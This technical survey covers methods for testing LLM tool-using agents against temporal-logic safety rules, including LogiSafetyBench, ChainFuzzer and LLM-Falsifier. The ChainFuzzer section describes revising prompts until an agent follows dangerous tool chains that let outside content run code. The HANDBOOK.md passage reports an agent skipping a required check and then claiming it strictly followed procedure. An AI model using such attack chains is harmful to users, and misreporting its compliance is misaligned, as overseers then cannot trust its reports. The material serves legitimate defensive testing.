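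One of Agent-C's rules requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C tried to make it. Agent-C stopped that refund. A falsifier would instead search for messages that lead the agent to attempt such a refund, so that the company learns what causes the failure. If it tested the agent with Agent-C running and used the same rule, it would find nothing, because Agent-C makes violations of that rule impossible. It could still search for messages that lead to blocked attempts, or use a separately written rule to find cases that Agent-C's rule misses.

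### Four scores for runs that obey the rule

The attack agent in RAS-Eval can read the trace of a failed attack, but the formula's result shows only that the attack failed. Two runs that satisfy the original payments rule, NOT((NOT verify) U transfer), show the same problem. In the *paid run*, the agent calls lookup, verify and then transfer, while in the *idle run* it calls lookup and stops. The table gives several scores for each of these runs and for a violating run (lookup, transfer, verify), which is included to check the sign of the scores. The violation rates are invented.

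| Score | Paid run | Idle run | Violating run |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false verdict | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Fewest edits, each costing 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cheapest edits, insertion 3, deletion 1 | +1 | +3 | −1 |
| Automaton steps from the last state | ∞ | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted share of sub-rules satisfied | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Violations in 50 repeats of the input | 4 | 0 | – |

### Counting edits

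*Quantitative monitoring of STL with edit distance* (Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) defines a robustness score for sampled signals. Like the original robustness degree, the score is the signed distance to the nearest trace with the opposite verdict, but the distance is the smallest total weight of the edits that turn the signal into that trace. Changing a value has a weight equal to the size of the change, and inserting or deleting a sample has a weight equal to the largest possible change.

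The definition carries over to tool calls, but if every edit has the same weight, the score only shows whether a run satisfies the rule. Dropping the verify call turns the paid run into a violation, and adding a transfer does the same to the idle run, so both score 1. Every other satisfying run also scores 1, because inserting a transfer at the beginning always breaks the rule. Every violating run scores −1, because inserting a verification at the beginning always repairs it.

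Unequal costs separate the runs. Suppose a forgotten call is a likelier slip than an uncalled-for one, so that deleting a call costs 1 and inserting one costs 3. A replacement is a deletion plus an insertion and costs 4. The method of Jakšić and colleagues finds the cheapest edits with an automaton, which here has three states: Unverified, Verified and Violated. A transfer leads from Unverified to Violated, a verification leads from Unverified to Verified, and the last two states have no exit. For each state, the algorithm stores the lowest cost of edits that would have brought the run there so far. For the paid run it computes:

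| After | Unverified | Verified | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| lookup | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| verify | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| transfer | 2 | 0 | 1 |

At the start, reaching Violated requires inserting a transfer, which adds 3 to the score. At the third row, the run can still be in Unverified if the algorithm deletes the verification, which adds 1. The real transfer then moves the run to Violated and adds nothing, so the score is 1. The idle run ends after the second row with a score of 3.

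If every edit has a positive weight, the score is never zero and its sign always matches whether the trace satisfies the formula. The score also depends only on which traces satisfy the formula, not on how the tester wrote it, which is an advantage over the recursive score built from minima and maxima. *An Algebraic Framework for Runtime Verification* (Jakšić, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) describes a single algorithm that adds up the changes, takes the largest one or returns a plain verdict, depending on which two operations the tester chooses. Process mining, which compares companies' event logs with their prescribed procedures, uses a related calculation. *What Automated Planning can do for Business Process Management* (2017) describes planners that find the best way to repair a log by adding and removing events until it satisfies a set of LTLf rules.

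Edit counts are most useful for guiding a search when a violation takes several events. If the rule allows at most three transfers per run, a run with one transfer is three insertions away from a violation and a run with three transfers is one away, so a search can move toward a violation by favoring runs with lower edit counts.

But an edit changes the record directly, while a falsifier can only change the input and run the agent again. The message "pay all outstanding invoices" might add ten transfers to the record through a single decision by the agent. Conversely, an agent might verify the payee in all of a million runs, even though deleting that one call from any run with a payment would produce a violation. The edited trace may also be impossible, for instance if the bank's software rejects any transfer without a code that verify returns. The edit weights could reflect such facts, but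 to set them the tester would have to know how the agent behaves, which is what the search is supposed to find out.

### Counting steps in the automaton

The second score is the smallest number of further events that would cause a violation, with the events so far unchanged. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) notes that, for traces with one activity per step, every finite-trace formula has a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the satisfying traces. The score is the length of the shortest path from the automaton's state at the end of the run to a rejecting state.

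The idle run ends in Unverified, one transfer away from Violated. The paid run ends in Verified, which has no path to Violated, so its score is infinite. The weighted edits rank the two runs in the opposite order. The score is zero if a run violates the rule and positive if it obeys, so it agrees with the verdict, but it doesn't distinguish small violations from large ones.

The step count guides the search poorly for this rule. It favours prompts that make the agent do nothing over prompts that make it pay, and an agent that has stopped may be very unlikely to take the one remaining step. Using the lowest count during the run doesn't help, because every run starts one step from a violation. The count guides the search better when a rule takes more steps to violate. Suppose a failed verification forbids transfers until another verification succeeds. A run without a failed verification is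 two steps from a violation, and a run that ends after a failed verification is one step away. The search can then concentrate on messages about payees whose details don't match.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Linear-time Temporal Logic guided Greybox Fuzzing*, showed that this kind of guidance works on ordinary software. Their tool, LTL-Fuzzer, tests network programs by sending them sequences of inputs. It builds the automaton for the negated formula, saves the part of each input sequence that made progress in it, and generates new inputs that start with that part. It selects among the saved beginnings by

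fitness = s/(s + a) + 1/n,

where s is the length of the path through the automaton so far, a is the number of steps still needed and n is the length of the saved input. On one known bug in a video-streaming program, LTL-Fuzzer needed 0.22 hours on average, while a version with the same monitor but no guidance from the automaton needed 1.42. On two bugs that reveal which user names exist on a server, guidance made no real difference. The tool also found 15 new bugs in widely used programs.

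Meng and colleagues assume that a program always responds to the same input in the same way, so the saved beginning leads back to the same state. A language model agent that samples its output may take another path, unless the tester restores the recorded conversation and continues from there. The second term of the fitness formula also becomes too large when the input to an agent is short. A single message with s = 1 and a = 2 scores 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, while three messages that get further, with s = 2 and a = 1, score only 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

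### Counting sub-rules

AgentLTL's compliance score is a graded number, so a tester might want to minimise it. In an example with the procedure lookup, verify, transfer, one rule covers the whole sequence (weight 4), two rules cover the pairs of neighbouring calls (weight 3 each), and three rules each require exactly one call to a given tool (weight 3 each), for a total weight of 19. The paid run satisfies every rule and scores 1. The idle run satisfies only the rule about the number of lookups and scores 3/19 = 0.16. The violating run has the right number of each call and does the lookup before the verification, so it scores 12/19 = 0.63.

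A search that minimised this score would select the idle run, which is safe, over the run that sent money without verification. The score measures how much of the procedure the agent carried out, so it has no sign that shows whether a run obeyed the payments rule. RAS-Eval's task completion rate, the average share of a task's completion formulas that a run satisfies, has the same limitation. Such scores suit training, where an agent that does nothing should score low. In a falsifier, a run should count as a violation exactly when it breaks the payments rule, and the share of sub-rules satisfied should at most be used to rank the runs that obey it. Even then, the tester has to choose sub-rules whose failure makes an unverified transfer more likely.

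### Repeating the input

The violation rate is the score that best reflects what the agent is likely to do. It is measured for an input, whereas the other scores are measured for a trace. In the invented example, the paid run happened to go well, but 50 repeats of its message produce four violations, an estimated rate of 8%. The message behind the idle run produces none, so the paid run's message is the more dangerous of the two.

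A violation rate is never negative, and any rate above zero means the search has already found a counterexample, even if most runs obey the rule. The rate is therefore a good guide for making an occasional violation frequent, but it gives little help in finding the first one. Two messages with true rates of 0.1% and 0.001% will usually both produce no violations in 50 runs each, and comparing them takes 100 runs of the agent.

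Repeating only the agent's decision after the lookup takes less computation than repeating whole runs. The tester restores the run to its state just after the lookup and samples the agent's next call many times. Any transfer at that point is a violation, so the share of transfers estimates the risk at that step. If token probabilities are available, the tester can compute the probability of a transfer call directly and use it to rank two messages, even when both probabilities are far too small for transfers to appear in samples. Both methods cover only the chosen step, and an agent that makes another lookup first may still skip verification later. Kamath and colleagues also note that commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which limits the direct calculation.

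## Choosing the tool sequence first and the wording second

There are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, but the payments agent has three tools, so it can make only 27 sequences of three calls. A tester can check them all against the rule NOT((NOT verify) U transfer) without running the agent. Thirteen break the rule because they contain a transfer with no earlier verification, and the other 14 obey it.

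The tester can therefore choose a sequence of tool calls first and then look for a message that leads the agent to it. A program can search the sequences exactly, and a language model can write the message. This gives the tester a target, although the agent may still respond to the message with quite different calls.

Developers already create training data this way. In *ToolLoop* (2026), a language model receives a sequence of functions and writes a user query that would require it. In *SAP* (2026), a program takes a random walk through a finite-state machine and executes the calls along the path, and a model then words the user's messages. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) hides some of the calls before the model writes the request. In its example, the user asks to book cinema tickets. The agent can infer that it must look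 up the showtimes first, because the booking tool needs a showtime. A hidden safety check is easier to miss, because a transfer goes through without one.

### From a regulation to an instruction

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests around hidden safety checks in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*. Their system, LogiSafetyGen, produces instructions that omit a step required by a regulation. A small example from the paper has three calls: CreateUser, Verify and GrantAccess.

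The system starts with the text of the regulation. GPT-5-mini (August 2025) extracts individual requirements and fits each one to one of two templates:

- *Operational restriction*, NOT((NOT P₁) U P₂): the action P₂ may not happen before the check P₁.
- *Instruction adherence*, G(P₁ → F P₂): whenever P₁ happens, P₂ must happen at some point afterwards.

The operational restriction has the same form as the payments rule. In the example it becomes NOT((NOT Verify) U GrantAccess). A program then discards every formula that refers to a nonexistent tool, such as verify_user when the real tool is called check_auth.

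Next, a *fuzzer*, a program that generates test cases, builds a trace one call at a time by depth-first search. It accepts a call only if the tool can run in the current state and the trace still obeys every formula. Otherwise it abandons that branch and tries another. Suppose it begins with CreateUser. GrantAccess could now run, since the user exists, but the monitor rejects it because no verification has taken place. The fuzzer tries Verify instead, after which GrantAccess passes both checks and completes the trace.

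According to the paper, the trace must satisfy every formula after each new call. A rule with "eventually" can still be satisfied until the run ends, so the fuzzer presumably checks instruction adherence only then.

The system then removes the calls to safety-critical tools, which leaves CreateUser followed by GrantAccess. A language model turns these into an instruction, here "Create a user and grant them access". Another model checks that the instruction is unambiguous and doesn't hint at the missing step. Each trace gets two instructions. The stepwise one lists the steps in order, such as "Create an account for Dana, then give that account access." The goal-only one describes just the outcome, such as "Dana needs to be able to use the system."

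The model under test receives the tool descriptions, the full regulation and one instruction, and writes a Python program that makes the calls. The program passes if it leaves the environment in the same final state as the fuzzer's trace and its own trace satisfies all the formulas. A program that calls only CreateUser and GrantAccess may reach the right final state but break the rule, which Song and colleagues call an *unsafe success*.

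### Reviewing the tasks and measuring their variety

The resulting benchmark, LogiSafetyBench, has 240 tasks in three domains: financial services (based on the EU's payment services directive), remote healthcare (US rules on health data) and smart homes (a European security standard for consumer devices). Each domain has 40 traces, with two instructions per trace.

Song and colleagues reviewed the formulas themselves and kept only the 73.9% they all agreed on. They also accepted 70.6% of the candidate tasks, so they reviewed about 340 to get 240. They interpret the 73.9% as a sign that the automatic translation works well. But a fully automatic system would have kept the other quarter too, and graded models against rules that at least one reviewer thought were wrong.

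They measured how varied the traces were using *adjacent transition coverage*, the number of different pairs of tools that appear one directly after the other, divided by the n² possible pairs for n tools. With the three tools in the example, the trace CreateUser, Verify, GrantAccess contains two of nine pairs, or 22%. They compared 40 traces per domain from the fuzzer with 40 that GPT-5-mini wrote under the same constraints.

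| Domain | Transitions, GPT-5-mini | Transitions, fuzzer | Safety tools used, GPT-5-mini | Safety tools used, fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote healthcare | 28.4% | 42.6% | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Financial services | 23.4% | 85.6% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Smart home | 30.1% | 63.3% | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The largest gain was in financial services, although the paper's discussion places it in healthcare. Song and colleagues attribute the language model's low coverage to its tendency to repeat the most likely sequences. Trace length may also matter, since a longer trace contains more pairs.

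Every trace from the fuzzer obeys the rules, so this coverage describes correct solutions and doesn't show how many kinds of violation the tasks can expose.

### Stepwise and goal-only instructions

Song and colleagues tested 13 models, none newer than 2025. GPT-5 (August 2025) passed 30 of the 40 smart-home tasks (75%) with stepwise instructions and 11 (28%) with goal-only instructions. Both sets of instructions come from the same 40 traces, so the difference is due to the wording.

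The stepwise instructions were meant to test whether models would follow a list of steps blindly and skip the check, but models did better with them. A model given only the goal must work out the ordinary steps as well as the hidden one, and it fails if it gets either wrong. Ordinary planning mistakes may therefore explain part of GPT-5's drop. The evidence for a safety problem is clearer for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), whose unsafe successes in healthcare became significantly more frequent with goal-only instructions. But in financial services, half of its goal-only attempts failed because it misused tools or made them up, errors that have little to do with the regulation.

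Like the payments rule, both templates restrict the order of calls but not their arguments. Anand and colleagues found the same gap in SOP-Bench, a benchmark of company procedures, so its evaluator accepts some incorrect traces.

### Do newer models find the hidden rule?

Tests on models released in 2026 suggest that agents still struggle to follow rules missing from the request. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Claude Fable 5 passed 36.2% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol 23.5% and GPT-5.5 21.5%. These rates are low partly because an attempt has to meet every criterion, and a task has 12.7 criteria on average. An agent that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 35% of attempts. When the researchers allowed one miss, the pass rate of Claude Opus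 4.8 rose from 21.9% to about 46%.

Some of the failures look like a missing Verify call. In one task, the handbook accepts laboratory results for six months, and the result on file was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 checked who had approved an expense, found a junior analyst's account, and wrongly concluded that the analyst was the finance controller. A formula about the order of calls would catch Gemini's mistake but accept the Opus run, because the check did come before the approval.

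Models also fail inconsistently. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that on an airline customer service benchmark, GPT-5.4 handled about 46% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 72%. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times, with manuals from four domains. Without their runtime protection, GPT-5.4 mini (2026) succeeded all five times on 21% to 62% of tasks, depending on the manual, and Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) on 23% to 64%.

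Agents break simpler rules much less often. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, completed 840 runs in July 2026 without using a forbidden tool. For each group of 84 Terra runs, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate was 3.5%. An agent can obey a ban on one tool by not using it, whereas a rule like the one about Verify requires it to add a call that nobody mentioned. HANDBOOK.md doesn't present each task in both stepwise and goal-only wording, so its results don't show whether the gap that Song and colleagues found has narrowed.

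### A fixed test set and a search

Like a falsifier, LogiSafetyGen has a search and a temporal monitor, but it searches for traces that obey the rules and finishes before the tested model runs. Every model then gets the same 240 instructions. If a model verifies the user but comes close to skipping the check, the benchmark records only a pass. A falsifier would use that near miss to choose a wording that makes a violation more likely.

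Fixed instructions are better for comparing models. A search produces different, deliberately difficult prompts for each model, so a model's failure rate depends on how well the search went. But a fixed set is of little use for finding faults in a model that already passes it.

The method is also a good starting point for a search because it solves part of the problem of admissible prompts. Every instruction has at least one solution that obeys the rules, and no instruction asks the model to skip the check, so the tester can't explain a violation as obedience to the user. To turn the benchmark into a falsifier, a tester could keep the hidden step and the formula and revise the wording after each run. The tester would have to review every revision for ambiguity, hints and wording that invites the violation.

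### Revising the prompt from the trace

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) adapts its prompts to the tested agent. It looks for security faults that arise when an agent combines several tools. For example, a user asks for a patch for a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let an unknown website run code on the user's computer.

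ChainFuzzer builds such chains backwards from their dangerous end. It first analyses the source code of each tool to find those that pass their input to a risky operation, such as running a command or querying a database. It then links two tools if the output of one can serve as the input of the other, or if one stores something that the other can read. Many of the resulting combinations make no sense, so a language model removes chains that no realistic task would require.

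This greatly reduces the search space. The 20 open-source applications in the study have about 50 tools each, which allows about 6.25 million four-call sequences per application. ChainFuzzer kept 2,388 chains across all 20, about 119 per application. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand, and in 183 every link was real. This check measures how many of the extracted chains are correct, but not how many real chains the analysis missed.

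The next step is to find a prompt that makes the agent follow a given chain:

1. A language model writes a step-by-step request based on the chain and the descriptions of its tools.
2. The agent runs, and ChainFuzzer records its reasoning, calls, arguments, results and errors.
3. A language model compares this trace with the chain and lists why they differ. The agent may have skipped a step, chosen another tool, passed on the wrong value or stopped to ask for confirmation.
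4. A language model changes the part of the prompt that caused the problem and leaves the rest alone.
5. The loop repeats until the agent has followed the chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.

Suppose the agent downloads a file but can't run it because the file was never saved. The comparison identifies the missing file, and the revised prompt tells the agent to save it first. The trace shows where the run departed from the intended chain, while a true-or-false verdict would have shown only that the agent didn't complete it. The search can therefore make progress without a graded trace score. LLM-Falsifier, which the next section covers, also has a language model propose new inputs from the results of earlier runs.

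The tested agents used GPT-5.1 (November 2025), and ChainFuzzer used GPT-4o (May 2024). In a sample of 200 chains with ten runs each, the agent followed the chain in 27.05% of runs with the initial prompt and 95.45% with the revised one. ChainFuzzer found a stable prompt for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains. The stability test, five successes in a row, is only moderately strict, since an agent that follows a chain 87% of the time passes it about half the time.

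It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from reading the trace, because the final prompt may have been revised many times and is compared with an unrevised one. A control is missing in which a language model rewrites the prompt just as often without feedback on what went wrong. It would be worth running, since Melcer and colleagues found that rewriting models often make little use of specific feedback.

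With the prompts fixed, ChainFuzzer checks whether harmful content placed in the chain would reach the risky operation. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (82.74%) required more than one tool. The whole analysis took 68 hours and 120.8 million tokens. Without chain extraction, ChainFuzzer found only 63 vulnerabilities, the same as the number that require a single tool. Without prompt revision, it found 96.

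Developers probably need to make fewer separate repairs than the total of 365 vulnerabilities suggests. Only 199 tools contain a risky operation, so some must account for several vulnerabilities each, and adding a check to one of those tools may fix all of its vulnerabilities. Wu and colleagues recommend putting checks there.

The prompts also limit what can be concluded about ordinary use. They list the steps of the chain in order, and revision makes them more explicit, so the results show that the application allows a dangerous sequence but not that an everyday message would lead to it. In 225 of the 365 cases, the harmful content comes from the user. That is serious for an agent that runs on a company's server and takes messages from strangers. It matters much less for an agent on the user's own computer, where the user could run the same command without the agent. In the other 140 cases,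 the content comes from an outside source, such as a web page, and could harm a user who meant no harm.

Wu and colleagues don't use temporal logic, but the target of each search is easy to write as a formula. For the example with the patch, it is

F(search AND F(download AND F(save AND F run))).

Finding a prompt that leads to this sequence is the same as falsifying the negated formula.

### Coverage as a goal

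A falsifier tries to lower the score of a single input, while many methods that start from sequences try to *cover* a list of items with a set of tests. This is straightforward in ordinary software testing. *Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts* (2026) selects call sequences that together include every transition in a model of the software, and the test program then makes those calls itself. An agent decides which calls to make, so choosing a sequence doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

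Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) measured the effect of this approach in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, using ten systems in which several agents share tools and hand tasks to one another. They took each test's target from a graph, had a language model write a scenario to reach it, and used a program to check whether the run did. The scenarios reached 54 of 75 permitted agent-tool combinations and 36 of 48 handovers. The tests also tried to provoke forbidden calls, for instance by tempting an agent that only directs customers to the right place into changing a seat reservation itself. They caused 23 violations across 248 restrictions. A restriction counts as tested only if the record shows that it came into play, for example through a refusal or an attempted call, so an idle agent gets no credit for avoiding forbidden calls.

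Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, used enumeration to look for gaps in existing safety benchmarks. A language model first lists sequences of tool calls and the ways each could go wrong. It then writes scenarios for them that vary the user's job, the business context and how much the user leaves to the agent. They also turned a benchmark's own cases into a short list of safety rules and added these to the agent's prompt one by one. The *uncovered rate* is the share of new scenarios in which the agent still acts unsafely with all the rules in place.

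This method had a higher uncovered rate than both alternatives in 31 of 36 comparisons across three benchmarks and three older models. On five sets of tools from one benchmark, the rate was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5, 19.8% to 33.4% for Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), and up to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B (April 2025).

The uncovered rate is a doubtful measure of coverage, though. It varies greatly between models on the same benchmark, so it partly measures how well a model applies the rules to new situations. Because it is a share of the scenarios, it can also fall when the tester adds more of them, which can't happen with a count of distinct transitions. In addition, a language model classifies the runs as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy on a related task was 91.5%, so its errors could account for a good part of GPT-5's rate.

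Chen and colleagues describe their test generation as "largely open-loop", meaning the results of earlier tests don't influence later ones. They suggest concentrating the search on the categories that produce the most failures, which would bring it closer to falsification.

### Covering sequences and minimising a score

The payments agent shows how far apart the two goals can be. Its three tools form nine ordered pairs, and the following trace contains all of them:

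verify, verify, lookup, lookup, transfer, transfer, verify, transfer, lookup, verify

This trace has full transition coverage but satisfies the rule, because it starts with a verification. A run consisting of a single transfer breaks the rule and covers no pairs.

The goals also lead to different choices of what to test next. Suppose a tester has already seen the run lookup, verify, transfer and knows that its message causes a violation in 8% of repeats. Another message leads to lookup, lookup, verify. A tester seeking coverage would choose the other message because the pair lookup–lookup is new. If the goal is a higher violation rate, the tester would keep working on the original message to make the violation more frequent.

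Transition coverage works poorly for temporal rules because it ignores everything before the current pair of calls. A lookup followed by a transfer violates the rule only if no verification came earlier. A better measure would count each call together with the state of the rule's automaton when the call is made. The payments agent can make three different calls in each of two states, Unverified and Verified, which gives six combinations. The ten-call trace covers four of them and misses the other two, a lookup and a transfer in the Unverified state. Because that transfer violates the rule, trying to cover all six combinations means searching for a counterexample.

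A score can then guide the search for each uncovered combination. The tester could also keep an archive with one cell for each sequence of calls, as Srikanth and colleagues did for styles of instruction, and store in each cell the wording with the highest violation rate. Coverage would determine which sequences to target.

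## A language model as the search procedure

LLM-Falsifier (Arjomandbigdeli et al., September 2026) keeps the classical falsification loop but uses a language model in place of the optimisation algorithm. The system under test, such as the car transmission, is still numeric, but the language model that chooses its next input reads text: the rule, the signal names and a record of earlier attempts.

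### The loop and its prompt

1. A program reads the system's files and collects the names and ranges of the inputs. It takes the names of the outputs from the rule.
2. The language model reads a prompt with this information and proposes one input. For the speed limit AT1, that is a list of ten pedal settings.
3. The simulator and the monitor score the input as usual. If there is no violation, the program adds the attempt to the prompt and the model proposes another input.

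The prompt shows the ten most recent attempts in order, regardless of their scores. A near miss disappears after ten more attempts, which could hurt long searches. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), the earlier method that inspired the loop, has the model propose several candidates at a time and shows it the best attempts so far.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt, each of which adds to the one before:

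| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| MP1 | The range of each input, and past inputs with their scores |
| MP2 | The formula, and the names of inputs and outputs |
| MP3 | Output values at the times of the control points |
| MP4 | The critical time, and the output values at that time |

With MP1, the model has about the same information as a numerical optimiser. With MP4, it also reads that the near miss's score of 0.419 came from second 20, when the speed was 119.6.

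### The critical time

The *critical time* is the moment in the trace that fixes the score. Let τ(φ, t) stand for the critical time of formula φ evaluated at time t. The definition follows the clauses of the score:

- Predicate: τ is t itself.
- NOT φ: the critical time of φ.
- φ AND ψ: the critical time of whichever part has the lower score.
- G[a,b] φ: τ(φ, t*), where t* is the moment in the window at which φ has its lowest score.
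- F[a,b] φ: the same, except that t* is the moment at which φ has its highest score.
- φ U[a,b] ψ: let t** be the moment with the highest candidate score, and t* the moment up to t** at which φ scores lowest. The critical time is τ(φ, t*) if φ's score at t* is no higher than ψ's score at t**, and τ(ψ, t**) otherwise.

If several moments in a window tie, the program takes the earliest.

For AT1, the critical time is the moment of highest speed. Nested operators need more care. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example G[0,10] F[1,3](x ≥ 0), which means that from every moment in the first ten seconds, x must reach at least 0 between one and three seconds later. The inner part scores lowest at second 2, where it covers seconds 3 to 5. In that window x is highest at second 3, so the critical time is second 3. Lowering x there reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.54. Lowering x only at second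 2 would not reduce the score, because every window that contains second 2 also contains second 3.

The critical time is little help on a plateau. Every drive that obeys AT51 gets the same score, +0.5, and already has it at second 0, so its critical time is always second 0.

### Results on the competition rules

The main test used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini (August 2025) with high reasoning effort on 21 rules for five systems, in the free input format. To save money, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues allowed LLM-Falsifier 100 simulations per run, while the tools from the 2025 competition had 1,500. They ranked the tools by successful runs out of ten, then by the mean number of simulations in those runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21 rules, including two ties.

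The table shows the number of successful runs for a selection of rules, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. FReaK is the best competing tool in every row. The CC rules concern five cars driving in a line, and the NN rules concern the levitating magnet.

| Rule | LLM-Falsifier | FReaK | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (4.8) | 0 |
| AT6b | 10 (4.7) | 10 (6.2) | 10 (251.3) |
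| CCx | 10 (9.0) | 10 (110.5) | 7 (338.1) |
| NNx | 10 (1.0) | 10 (192.3) | 0 |
| CC4 | 5 (58.6) | 10 (176.7) | 0 |
| NN | 1 (97.0) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

LLM-Falsifier found a violation with the first simulation in every run on six rules: AT1, AT2, NNx, CC1, CC2 and a rule that an F-16 aircraft must not hit the ground. FReaK also needed only one simulation for the aircraft rule. The model makes its first proposal before it receives any score, so these six results show that its initial proposals are good but don't show that it can use scores to improve them. The results on CCx and the AT6 rules, where it needed several attempts, are better evidence of a guided search.

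The smaller budget may explain some of the failures. FReaK needed 176.7 simulations on average for CC4, more than LLM-Falsifier's budget. The budget doesn't explain the result on NN, because uniform sampling would succeed within 100 simulations in about nine runs out of ten. The model's proposals were worse than random ones on NN. LLM-Falsifier also failed in every run on AT51, AT54 and a harder variant of NN.

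Each iteration on the transmission took 81.8 seconds on average with gpt-5-mini, so a run that uses all 100 simulations takes over two hours. With low reasoning effort, gpt-5-nano took 10.9 seconds and the open model gpt-oss-20b took 4.4 seconds (both released in August 2025). Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues recommend the method mainly for systems whose simulations are resource-intensive.

They describe LLM-Falsifier as, to their knowledge, the first falsifier of its kind, but GLLMPro, which entered the 2026 competition, works in much the same way. According to Khandait and colleagues, GLLMPro prompts GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time and discards duplicates and invalid inputs before simulating. With a limit of 1,500 simulations in the fixed format, it falsified NN in all ten runs, after an average of 158.2 simulations, compared with 277.2 for uniform sampling.

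Other tools use language models to propose whole test scenarios. In *LLM-attacker*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) had several language-model agents choose which vehicles should endanger a self-driving car, then refined the scenarios based on how the car performed. *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) adds feedback from a human expert to the scenarios a model writes.

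### Names, rules and simple guesses

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared the four prompts using gpt-5-nano. With MP1, the model needed an average of 25.2 simulations to falsify AT1 and failed in one run of ten. With MP2, which names the signals and states the rule, it needed an average of 1.4 and never failed. In its written reasoning about the same rule, gpt-oss-20b chose full throttle and no brake directly from the signal names.

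MP2 adds the names and the rule together, so the comparison can't show which helped. Later additions mattered more on AT6a, where a driver has to gain speed without revving the engine. MP1 succeeded in seven of ten runs, roughly what uniform sampling would achieve within 100 simulations. MP3 succeeded in all ten after 15.3 simulations on average, and MP4 after 9.7. But adding the critical time did not help on CC4, where MP3 succeeded in three runs and MP4 in none. With ten runs per rule, differences of this size may be due to chance.

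More information sometimes made the search worse. On CC5, MP1 succeeded in all ten runs after 12.0 simulations on average, while MP2 succeeded in five after 59.0. GLLMPro, which is also given the rule, succeeded on CC5 in seven runs after 250.9 simulations, while uniform sampling succeeded in all ten after 37.4. CC5 has three levels of nested time windows, and a model with a wrong plan for breaking such a rule may keep following it.

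The first simulation falsified NNx in all ten runs, even with MP1, when gpt-5-nano had neither names nor a rule. The model may have started with a regular input, such as the middle of every range, which random sampling almost never produces. Regular inputs would also do well on AT1. Holding each pedal at its minimum, middle or maximum gives nine drives, one of which is the counterexample with full throttle and no brake. Trying the nine in random order would find it after five simulations on average, about as many as FReaK needed. A fixed list of regular inputs would be a fairer baseline for first guesses than uniform sampling.

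### Separating understanding from familiarity

The models may also have seen these benchmarks in training, because the transmission rules have been public for about a decade and the competition publishes its counterexamples. The failures on AT51 and AT54 suggest that the models did not simply recall those counterexamples, but the models may still have learned how the benchmark behaves.

In related optimisation problems, familiarity with the function helps a language model. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 (all 2026) search for the optima of five well-known mathematical functions, both in their plain form and disguised by reordering, reversing and stretching the inputs and rescaling the output. When proposing one point at a time, Opus 5 found the exact optimum of the plain Ackley and Rastrigin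 functions but not of the disguised versions. Its reasoning showed that it recognised functions from the points it had evaluated, including two simpler ones in disguise. Bayesian optimisation did about equally well with and without the disguise. The optimum of Ackley and Rastrigin usually lies at the centre of the search space, so the disguise may also have removed an easy guess.

In *LLM-ACES* (2026), Qwen3-32B (April 2025) recovered equations from data less accurately when neutral labels replaced the names of systems and variables. The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because neutral labels remove both a cue for recalling the equations and the meaning that a model could reason from.

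In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) studied this ambiguity with TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave over time. When they replaced the names in 111 tasks with random strings, the share of correct specifications from Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28% to 18%. Most of the drop came from the grading, which required exact names that the task descriptions often left out. Grading by behaviour reduced the drop to about 3 percentage points. They then trained two copies each of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (2024) and Gemma 4 31B (2026) on different halves of the tasks. Renaming lowered scores even on tasks that a copy had not trained on, by 4.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. A test for recall therefore has to subtract the drop that strange names cause on their own.

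A falsification test could use the same design. The tester would need a public benchmark and a newly built system that no model has seen, each with real names and with neutral ones. Suppose the share of runs that find a violation within ten simulations is:

| | Real names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 95% | 40% |
| New system | 80% | 45% |

In this invented example, neutral names cause a drop of 35 points on the new system, where recall is impossible, and 55 on the public one. The extra 20 points are evidence that the model is familiar with the public system. The tester should also rescale the inputs, since a brake range of 0 to 325 could identify the benchmark. The test needs several systems of each kind because systems also differ in difficulty.

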